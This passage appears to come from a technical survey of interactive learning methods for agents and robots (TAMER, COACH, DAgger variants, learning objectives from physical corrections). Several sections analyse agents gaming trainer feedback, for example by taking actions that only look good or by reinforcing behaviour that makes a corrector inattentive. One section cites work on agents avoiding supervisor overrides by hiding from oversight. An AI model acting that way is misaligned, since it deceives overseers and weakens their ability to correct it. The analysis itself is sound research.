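e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the state and action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e.

At each step the program multiplies the old trace by λ, a number from 0 to 1, and adds the newest action that the trainer could have reacted to. Feedback then affects every action in the trace, but it affects older actions less. It affects only one action when λ is 0 and a long stretch of behaviour when λ is close to 1.

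### Training a robot and making it forget

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer gave feedback with a game controller that had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action from a second earlier counted for about 21 per cent as much as the newest one. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still counted for about 83 per cent as much.

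The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that the behaviour worked. Three were simple: following a pink ball, keeping a set distance from the ball by approaching and backing away, and hiding from it. The other two required the trainer to combine lessons. The trainer taught the robot to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder by teaching it to approach and turn away from each object separately. The trainer taught it to go to the cylinder by first teaching it to follow the ball, then using the ball to lure it to the cylinder and pressing +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

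With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours. It forgot part of the ball lesson while learning about the cylinder, and TAMER had no way to reinforce a long stretch of behaviour as the +4 button did in COACH. However, the trainer was a co-author who knew what COACH could do and taught in a way that suited it. The study shows that COACH can use these teaching methods, but not that an untrained person would succeed with them.

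MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to how TAMER treats the size of feedback, and set up a case that triggered it every time. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

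An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a rating of 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward. A single reward of +1 for staying gives an error of 1 − 5 = −4. If each update removes half the error, the prediction for staying drops to 3, which is below 3.5, so the robot moves forward even though the feedback for staying was positive.

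Suppose that a COACH robot in the same position stays with probability 0.8 and moves forward with probability 0.2. In a common type of policy, each action has a preference score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The update changes the score of the action taken by α × f × (1 − p), where p is the action's current probability. If the robot stays and is praised, with α = 0.5 and f = 1, the score for staying rises by 0.1 and the score for moving forward falls by 0.1. The probability of staying rises from 80 to about 83 per cent, and any praise, however faint, would raise it.

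Unlearning affects how well correction works as a defence. A trainer needs to know that a correction will last, and with TAMER a later, well-meant signal can undo it. The agent gains nothing from this, so it is not specification gaming.

### The neural-network versions

TAMER and COACH in their original forms both relied on simple linear models. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's model with a neural network that learned from the game screen. They also changed the error so that each recent action is compared with the feedback separately:

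loss = c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)².

The program stored all the feedback and learned from it repeatedly, since people gave only about one signal every 25 steps.

Nine people tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers. When nine trainers used the original TAMER with the same images, their agents learned nothing useful.

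An agent that learns from step-by-step judgements is therefore not always limited to what its trainer can do. The trainer doesn't have to bowl well, only to recognise good bowling, which is easy because the pins fall within seconds and in plain view. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving feedback. Warnell and colleagues found that agents learned less well when the program assumed quick reactions, because it then gave too little credit to the throw. They tested only bowling, where the trainer's approval and the score are hard to separate.

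Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, made a similar change to COACH. Their Deep COACH agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in Minecraft, using only screen images as input. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Two of the authors served as the trainers, and the team left tests with inexperienced users to later work.

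The patrol task shows why a comment on behaviour can be easier to get right than a reward function. Arumugam and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded at each corner and penalised for crossing the room would stand in one corner and collect the reward. A human trainer can praise walking and stop praising when the agent loiters. Arumugam and colleagues did not run the reward-driven agent for comparison.

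When Arumugam and colleagues ran Deep TAMER, it learned to reach the gold block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. The alternation resembles a praise loop, but they attribute it to the delay window, which applied feedback for a left turn to the adjacent right turn as well. Both Deep TAMER and Deep COACH sometimes forgot part of the patrol. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few more updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER never did.

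The original COACH had the opposite problem. It sometimes settled on one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect this happened because it mapped complex images directly to a few actions. It can happen because the update includes the factor 1 − p, so a punishment at p = 0.999 moves the action's score only 1/200 as far as one at p = 0.8. Deep COACH counters this with a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so a few feedback signals can change the agent's preferred action. A person correcting the agent needs it to stay this responsive as much as they need it to retain what it has learned, but these two goals conflict.

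### What the E-COACH proofs guarantee

All these results depend on how a few people happened to give feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what a COACH learner would do if the trainer consistently followed one of three rules. The trainer might report the immediate reward for each step, give 1 for an action that matches a target policy and 0 otherwise, or report the advantage.

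The original COACH can go wrong because it ignores the discount factor, γ. For example, suppose going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH always prefers left because it acts as if γ were 1, while TAMER would always go right because it considers only the immediate feedback. Episodic COACH (E-COACH) fixes COACH's problem by multiplying each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps into the episode. It also sets λ to 1, so the eligibility trace covers the whole episode.

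Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three rules:

- **Immediate reward.** E-COACH follows the gradient of the expected discounted return, as ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning does. It reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, which is a flat spot that is not an optimum.
- **Match with a target policy.** The target policy earns 1 at every step, which no other policy can beat, so the policy that is best for the feedback is the one the trainer wants.
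- **Advantage.** The updates have the same average direction as under immediate reward, so the same guarantee applies.

The proof for immediate reward weakens the idea that COACH avoids praise loops. The trace applies feedback to earlier actions as well as the latest one, so an action receives its own feedback, plus λ times the next, plus λ² times the one after, and so on. This is the formula for return with λ in place of γ. If a trainer's ratings for each move stay fixed, a COACH learner with a long trace is therefore maximising their discounted sum. In the dog's garden, a trace with λ = 0.95 per step would make endless looping worth about 2.6, compared with 1 for going into the house.

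Advantage feedback removes the incentive. Shah and colleagues' proof relies on the expected advantage of an agent's own future behaviour always being zero, because an agent cannot on average do better than its own average. A dog that has settled into the loop gets no praise for going round again, but still gets praise for a step into the house. COACH's protection therefore depends on the trainer no longer praising what the agent already does, whereas TAMER's is built into the learner and works even if the trainer never adapts.

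The proof that it is safe to reward actions for matching a target policy assumes that an agent following that policy receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the feedback ends when the dog enters the house, going straight in earns 1, while walking one lap first earns about 4.8 at γ = 0.99 (nothing for the two steps through the garden, then 1 for each of five correct steps, discounted). The guarantee needs either a task that continues after the goal, as in Knox and Stone's continuing maze, or a trainer who keeps giving rewards.

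Shah and colleagues show that E-COACH does well on the trainer's task if every policy that is best for the feedback is also best for the task. The guarantee therefore assumes that an agent cannot game the feedback by maximizing it. They also tested the methods on a 10-by-10 grid, where a program supplied the feedback. E-COACH did well under all three feedback rules. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages, although they note that it coped with advantages in other experiments.

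### Bad actions that look good

Neither method can distinguish an action that is good from one that only looks good to the trainer. Knox and Stone based the first version of TAMER on the principle that behaviour is correct if and only if the trainer considers it correct. If a trainer presses +1 because the robotic claw in front of the camera appears to hold the object, TAMER raises its predicted rating for that movement and COACH raises the movement's probability. Both will then produce the movement more often, and neither separately measures whether the object is in the claw.

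TAMER and COACH differ in how an agent would come to take an action that misleads the trainer. A TAMER agent is myopic, so it has to stumble on the action or predict a high rating for it because it resembles actions the trainer has praised. Such a prediction can happen in any new situation, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted rating will favour actions it has overrated. A trainer who is watching can lower the predicted rating by punishing the action, but TAMER agents can also keep working after the trainer has left.

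COACH has no predicted ratings to overestimate, though its policy can also apply feedback to situations where it doesn't belong. Its long traces also risk reinforcing behaviour that merely put the trainer in a generous mood. When the trainer pressed +4, the TurtleBot strengthened what it had been doing for minutes beforehand, which would have included any such behaviour. TAMER's window for the car closed after 0.6 seconds and Deep TAMER's after four seconds, so neither leaves much time for this to happen.

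The experiments with Tetris, bowling, Minecraft and the robot offer little evidence on any of these risks, because the trainers could see everything that mattered. The wider field has the same gap. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) concentrates on how well agents learn, partly because many of the studies do not analyse whether the agents learned what people intended.

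*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) turns TAMER's evaluative feedback into corrective feedback by letting the trainer follow a −1 with a statement such as "turning left would have been better". The program then learns from two examples, the bad action and the better one, and an extra term in the error pushes its internal representations of them apart.

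In three simulated tasks, agents learned faster with these statements than with plain TAMER, especially early in training. The advantage remained when the trainer gave less feedback or some of it was random. The same number of correct but unrelated examples helped less, so the contrast with the agent's own mistake seems to matter. A computer program played the trainer throughout, and Karalus and Lindner leave open how people would give such feedback and how much effort it would take. Their trainer also names a better action only after a −1, so a trainer fooled into giving +1 offers no correction.

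## What does a demonstrated fix teach that a score does not?

When the TurtleBot's trainer pressed −1, the robot learned that one of its five movements was wrong, and it had to find out by trial which of the other four was right. A corrective demonstration removes this search, because the person shows the right action in a situation the robot got itself into. It also changes the learner's objective from increasing its total score to matching the demonstrated action.

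### How DAgger works

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, records an expert at work and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. The record covers only situations the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, encountered this problem with Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against one because the record had no examples of getting out, and more recordings of the expert did not help.

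Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

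Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger with a human expert on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Policies trained on the expert's own laps kept falling however many laps were used, because the laps were nearly all alike. Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. A score of three falls in a lap would have shown that the lap was bad, but not how to steer at the edge.

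### How mistakes add up

Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that J is a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the chance that the imitator departs from the expert, π*, in a situation that the expert would meet. For plain imitation, the guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it, so doubling the length of a run doubles both the number of chances for a mistake and the number of steps it can spoil. Suppose a car has an error rate of 0.001 over a run of 100 steps, and its first mistake puts it in a ditch for the rest of the run. The car loses about 5 steps on average, and the bound allows for 10.

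DAgger trains the policy on situations that the learner itself reaches, which gives a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always undo the damage within five steps, u would be at most about 5. With both error rates at 0.001, and leaving out DAgger's constant, the extra cost grows as follows:

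| Steps in the run | Plain imitation (T²ε) | DAgger with u = 5 (uTε_N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 1 |
| 400 | 160 | 2 |

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Its learner must copy the expert in a messier range of situations, so ε_N may well be higher than ε. The number of training rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT. Where a mistake is irreversible, as at the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Both bounds are also relative to the expert's performance. If the expert is bad at the task, J(π*) is high, and copying the expert faithfully will not lower it.

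### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger's third step is hard for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second task in which a robot receives 20 commands a second produces 600 situations to label, and the person has to estimate the right command for each one. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adds that people steer by feeling how the car responds. A driver whose steering doesn't control the car gets no such feedback. If control switches back and forth between driver and program, the wheel seems to lag, and the driver may overcorrect.

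HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) avoids this by giving the person full control from takeover until they hand it back. Only the person's actions during takeovers go into the training data. In a driving simulation, HG-DAgger had fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner drove more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had degraded the labels. In a small test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this test was too small to provide strong statistical evidence.

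In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the person keeps their sense of touch in another way. They hold a handle on the robot and nudge it while its policy continues to act, and the system records the forces as well as the movements.

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself, but Mandlekar and colleagues keep it in a method they call intervention-weighted regression. They store the person's and the robot's actions separately and draw equally from both in training. If the robot acted for 9,000 steps and the person for 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. They reason that people tend to take over where a task demands precision, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, so the timing of a takeover shows which parts are difficult. The robot's own steps keep the new policy close to the old one, so it continues to reach the situations for which it has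 corrections.

Mandlekar and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, giving each about the same amount of human data. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Training data and method | Threading a rod through a ring | Making coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (30 demonstrations) | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3 | 87.5 |

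On the threading task, corrections were worth no more than ordinary demonstrations until the learner gave them the right weight.

### How much a correction adds to a demonstration

Recent work on physical robots mostly finds that corrections are more useful than full demonstrations, though by very different amounts. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-armed robot to hang up a shirt. When the robot was about to fail, a person steered it back to a familiar situation and then showed it how to complete the step. This used human data at least twice as efficiently as full demonstrations did. HG-DAgger, another correction method, also beat full demonstrations with the same amount of data. With five hours of data, the robot trained with RaC succeeded in 78.3 per cent of trials, while an earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75 per cent on a similar task. Those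 two systems used different policies and set-ups, so the comparison with full demonstrations in Hu and colleagues' own laboratory is more reliable.

The retreat is useful to learn from a person because a score could easily make it harmful. If a robot were rewarded for each completed stage, it could keep collecting reward by undoing a stage and completing it again, like the dog's laps through the garden. Hu and colleagues' robot copies the retreat but receives no reward for it.

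Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, report results that let readers compare five corrected runs with 20 extra demonstrations. They started from X-VLA, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They measured success over 25 trials, so each trial accounts for four percentage points.

| Task | 10 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations + 5 corrected runs, HG-DAgger | 10 demonstrations + 5 corrected runs, PHIL | 30 demonstrations |
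|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 0% | 68% | 92% | 0% |
| Cooking a carrot | 40% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 32% | 32% | 64% | 60% |

With HG-DAgger, five corrected runs greatly improved performance on the drawer task, helped as much as 20 more demonstrations on the carrot task, and did not help on the towel task. In PHIL, Jiang and colleagues' own method, a headset shows the operator where the robot is about to move, so the operator can step in before the error. The robot keeps planning during the takeover but does not act on its plans, and training then makes the operator's action more likely than the planned action it replaced.

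In a separate test with a different type of policy, Jiang and colleagues gave both methods identical corrections. Learning from the rejected plans as well raised success from 40 to 68 per cent on the towel and from 28 to 52 per cent on the carrot, but only from 36 to 40 per cent on the drawer. As in Karalus and Lindner's simulations, the contrast between the mistake and the fix seems to add information beyond the fix itself. But when Jiang and colleagues mixed early and late corrections, PHIL's success rate fell to 20 per cent or less on every task, while HG-DAgger did better with the mixture than with either kind alone.

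In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report another large gain, with two rounds of DAgger raising average progress by about 73 percentage points on two long tasks that required both hands. Their original demonstrations came from people wearing instrumented grippers, which recorded how the hands moved but not how hard they pushed. The corrections supplied something the demonstrations lacked, so the gain does not show how much corrections help in general. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes clothes-folding experiments in which extra expert data brought diminishing returns while interventions at the robot's own points of failure continued to help. It cautions against turning this into a general scaling claim.

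### Why an imitator gains nothing by steering its corrector

All of these results concern skill. The case for corrections as a defence against gaming rests on the form of the objective. In each round, DAgger and HG-DAgger look for the policy π with the lowest average error,

L(π) = [ℓ(π, s₁, a₁) + ℓ(π, s₂, a₂) + … + ℓ(π, sₙ, aₙ)] / n,

where each s is a recorded situation, each a is the person's action in it, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. By the time training starts, every s and every a is fixed. No policy can lower its error by making the person more lenient, because the person's answers are already in the file.

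Suppose the CoastRunners boat slows down near the lagoon, and this reassures the corrector, who then fails to notice it circling. If training maximizes the boat's total feedback from the corrector, avoiding criticism for circling raises its return and reinforces slowing down. If the boat is instead trained to imitate the corrector, training compares slowing down only with what the corrector did at that same spot, so the corrector's later inattention does not reinforce it.

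This protection is stronger than TAMER's. Both agents ignore later feedback, but an imitator picks the action it predicts the person would take, while a TAMER agent picks the one it predicts the trainer would rate highest, even if that action only looks good.

DAgger's stated goal leaves a gap in the argument. The goal is a policy that agrees with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches, so a learner that pursued it directly could cheat by steering into situations where agreement is easy. Suppose a car on a winding road disagrees with the expert on ten of every 1,000 steps. It could cut that to three by taking three wrong turns into a ditch, where the expert can only say "brake", and agreeing on the other 997 steps. Ross and colleagues avoid this direct optimisation because it is mathematically difficult, and fit each policy to recorded data instead. Only the last step, choosing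 the best of the finished policies, compares them on situations they reach themselves. That step creates only weak pressure towards cheating, because it chooses among a handful of candidates. A designer can also remove it, since Ross and colleagues show that picking one of the policies at random carries the same guarantee.

Reward learners can also be indifferent to a supervisor, depending on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose chosen actions a supervisor sometimes replaces. An agent that directly searches for the policy with the highest total reward has an incentive to avoid the replacements, for example by hiding from oversight. Q-learning, a standard method, ignores the replacements because it values each action as if the agent will always be free to act on its choices. The argument for imitators does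 not extend to systems such as HACO, which maximise a value derived from takeovers, or to systems that combine corrections with a reward.

Ross, Kelly, Mandlekar and their colleagues measured falls, collisions and completed tasks. They did not look for attempts to influence the expert, so the argument is logical but has had little direct testing.

### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator with no incentive to cheat can still learn the wrong rule. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one with the dashboard in view and one with only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since drivers brake for more than an instant, the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the first network learns to brake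 when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the pedestrian as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The experts were trained programs. Imitators given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the others but played worse.

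Earlier results from a realistic driving game show the same pattern. A policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

DAgger can repair this, because a confused car will sooner or later roll towards a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert will say "brake". But it took hundreds of expert labels in the simpler control task and tens of thousands in the harder one. De Haan and colleagues' own repair is more selective. They train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs hidden. With three inputs there are eight combinations, each a different guess about what the expert responds to. They then choose between the guesses in one of two ways:

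- **Expert queries.** They run the network, find the situations in which the guesses disagree most, and ask the expert about those.
- **Trial runs.** They let different guesses control the agent and compare the total reward of each run.

In the two control tasks, both methods identified the right inputs, and the trial runs closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes. In the Atari games, only the trial runs worked. De Haan and colleagues think that agreement with the expert didn't predict performance well enough there. The trial runs reintroduce a score, which could be flawed, but a flawed score can do less damage here because it only chooses between policies that all learned to imitate the same expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a later method that hides the confusing inputs without expert queries or trial runs of the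 policy.

Replacing imitation with a learned reward does not avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes research on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons also relied on the wrong features, even when there were many comparisons.

### A wrong lesson or a gamed objective?

The Pong result looks like gaming, since the worse player scored better on the training measure, but the two differ in how the objective rates the bad behaviour where it happens. The boat's score is high in the lagoon, so more training there strengthens the circling. The confused car has a low error only on the expert's recordings. Once an expert labels the moment when it fails to brake, its error there is high, and further training pushes it towards braking.

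The same test applies to a habit Jiang and colleagues noticed. Robots trained on late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, about ten times as often as robots trained on early ones. Late corrections begin with backing out of a mistake, so the training data contain many of these movements. The robots gained nothing from making them unnecessarily, and had learned the movement without learning when to use it.

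Copying an expert's mistake is a borderline case of specification gaming. If a person demonstrates a grasp and wrongly believes that the robotic claw is holding the object, the robot can match the demonstration perfectly and still fail the task. This literally meets the definition, but the imitator is limited to its expert's errors, whereas a reward maximiser can search for errors that nobody has thought of.

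### Limits of the person who corrects

An imitator is likewise limited by its expert's abilities. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. Leike and colleagues say it may act faster or more consistently than a person, but doubt that imitation alone can compete with other ways to train agents in the long run. *OHP-RL* (2026) combines people's interventions with reinforcement learning partly because the interventions are limited in quality and coverage.

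The quality of human corrections falls as robots become harder to control. *ROVE* (2026) treats people's interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, and cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump. Kelly and colleagues' mathematics also allows for the person reacting to something the robot cannot sense. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the car can only associate the braking with something else.

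HG-DAgger also depends on the person noticing danger quickly, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people can't. The method partly addresses this by recording how uncertain the policy was whenever the person stepped in, then using those records to set a threshold for warning of risk. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started in situations where the policy's uncertainty was above the threshold. The warning covers only mistakes about which the policy is uncertain.

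These methods treat uncorrected errors differently. In DAgger, the expert labels every situation, so an error persists only if the expert makes it too. HG-DAgger records nothing when the expert does not intervene, so the error may remain. Intervention-weighted regression trains the robot to repeat any action the person did not correct. Mandlekar and colleagues describe the person's interventions as an implicit reward and derive the method from the goal of maximising return.

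RaC applies a stricter filter, copying the robot's own runs only if they reach the end of the task without help. This is sensible when success is obvious, as with a shirt on a hanger. If a robot could appear to succeed when it had failed, the filter would keep the runs that fooled the observer and discard some that visibly failed. The robot would still have no incentive to plan a deception, but over many rounds the filter could favour one that arose by accident.

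## How does a robot infer an objective from a push, and where does this go wrong?

A robot that infers the reason for a correction can apply that reason in other situations, while one that only copies what the person did may learn nothing about them. If someone pushes the robot's arm towards the table because a cup dropped from high up would break, the robot can carry the cup low for the rest of the task, and over a second table too. But the robot represents the inferred reason as a reward function, so it is again maximising a number.

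Most robots that work close to people treat a push as a disturbance. They yield like a spring and return to the planned path when the person lets go, so someone who wants the robot to carry a cup lower has to keep pushing until the task is over. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should learn from the push instead. The paper assumes that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong.

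### From a push to new weights

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fullest account of the method. The robot describes any path by a few features, such as its length, its height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each Φ is the value of one feature over the whole path, and each θ is its weight. The robot knows the features, but only the person knows the right weights. After a push, the robot takes four steps:

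1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The two ends stay where they were, and the bend fades out on either side of the pushed point, as in a springy wire.
2. It calculates the features of the planned path and of the bent path.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference: new θᵢ = old θᵢ + α × [Φᵢ(bent path) − Φᵢ(planned path)], where α is the step size.
4. It plans the path with the highest reward under the new weights and follows that.

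The plus sign is right when a larger sum is better. Some papers on the same method minimise the sum instead and write a minus sign, which has the same effect because the weights then have the opposite meaning.

The rule comes from a simple model of the person. Losey and colleagues assume that the bent path is better than the planned one by the person's standards, though not necessarily the best possible. The robot therefore looks for weights that make the bent path score well above the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from its old weights. With ΔΦ for the list of feature differences, it maximises

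θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α.

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives θ = θ_old + α × ΔΦ, which is the rule in step 3.

From a push, a robot can rule out every feature of its path that the push leaves unchanged as the reason for the correction, and it can see which way to adjust the others. A single score for the whole path doesn't provide this information.

In a simulation, Losey and colleagues compared this method with adopting the bent path. The robot had to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. The robot that adopted the bent path made only local changes, and the simulated person had to keep correcting it. The robot that updated its weights replanned the whole route and avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

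### One push, two lessons

Suppose a laptop sits near the edge of a table and a robot plans to carry a cup over the laptop. The owner pushes the robot's arm towards the middle of the table. She cares only about the laptop, but the push also moves the arm further from the edge. The robot has one feature for distance from the laptop and another for distance from the edge, each averaged over the path and scaled from 0 to 1. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5.

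| | Distance from laptop | Distance from table edge |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bent path | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| New weight, updating both | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New weight, updating only the larger change | 0.2 | 0 |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to avoid the laptop, as the owner wanted, but also to avoid the edge, which she never asked for. Avoiding the edge can do harm later. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the table the next day and the robot has two routes of equal length. One runs along the edge, at a distance of 0.5 from the laptop and 0.2 from the edge. The other runs through the middle, at a distance of 0.3 from the laptop and 0.8 from the edge. The first route scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the second scores 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14. The robot therefore takes the second route, which passes closer to the laptop.

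This is small-scale specification gaming of an objective that the robot inferred from an honest correction. The inferred reward and the owner's real preference rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the reward is a hackable proxy by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The owner can push again if she is watching, but she may overshoot. If her second push raises the laptop distance by 0.2 and lowers the edge distance by 0.4, the weights on those distances become 0.3 and −0.1, and the robot prefers to be near the edge.

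To fix this, Losey and colleagues assume that each push is about one feature and update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the edge weight stays at 0, and the robot correctly takes the route along the edge. The person can still correct other features with later pushes.

The remedy works only if the intended feature is also the one that changes most. If the first push had raised the edge distance by 0.5 instead of 0.2, the robot would have learned about the edge instead of the laptop. Which change is largest also depends on how the designer scaled the features. And the rule assumes that changing one weight mainly changes the matching feature of the best path, which is doubtful when two features tend to rise and fall together.

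### Testing the method with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the basic method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm with seven joints carried a cup in three tasks and made one mistake in each. It tilted the cup in one, carried it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that yielded to them without learning. The researchers showed participants the target path and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

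People used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot, and its motion was closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning robot an average of 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the yielding one. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant said it seemed to switch into another mode after a hard enough push.

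The experiment measured task performance separately from participants' opinions, but it could not have shown whether the robot learned a wrong lesson like the one about the table edge. In each task the robot had only two features, path length and the one that needed correcting, and the researchers measured performance only on the second.

Losey and colleagues report a second experiment, in which the robot could learn the wrong lesson from a push. Twelve people corrected a robot whose objective had three features: path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. The robot carried the cup too high in both tasks, and in one of them it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person worked with a version that updated all its feature weights after a push and a version that updated only one, and knew which was which.

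| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better with single updates |
| Error in cup angle on the final learned path | Smaller with single updates | Smaller with single updates |
| Error in height on the final learned path | Larger with single updates | Smaller with single updates |
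| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with single updates | Fewer with single updates |

Single updates thus protected what the robot already did correctly, but they made the height harder to fix when only the height was wrong. They did not significantly reduce the force people used or the time they spent pushing. Losey and colleagues suggest that single updates help more as the teaching task becomes more complex.

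Participants said that the robot with single updates was better at learning what they meant and that they had to undo its mistakes less often, but they did not rate their own success in teaching it any higher. Their preference is understandable, since it is annoying when a robot unlearns something it used to do well. But when only the height was wrong, the robot they preferred finished with the larger height error, so their approval was not a reliable measure of the outcome.

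### Pushes that make sense only together

The update rule treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants it on the other side without squeezing or stretching the bag, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but deforms the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

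Li and colleagues' robot judges the whole sequence. For each candidate set of weights θ, it calculates

E(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵏ R(ξₖ; θ) − c Σ ‖uₖ‖².

Here K is the number of pushes so far, ξₖ is the path after push k and uₖ is the force of that push. The first sum adds up the paths' rewards, with a factor δ that reduces the influence of earlier paths. The second subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, since people are unlikely to make pushes they don't need. The robot compares E(θ) with the highest value that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights. The closer the person came to that maximum, the more likely those weights are.

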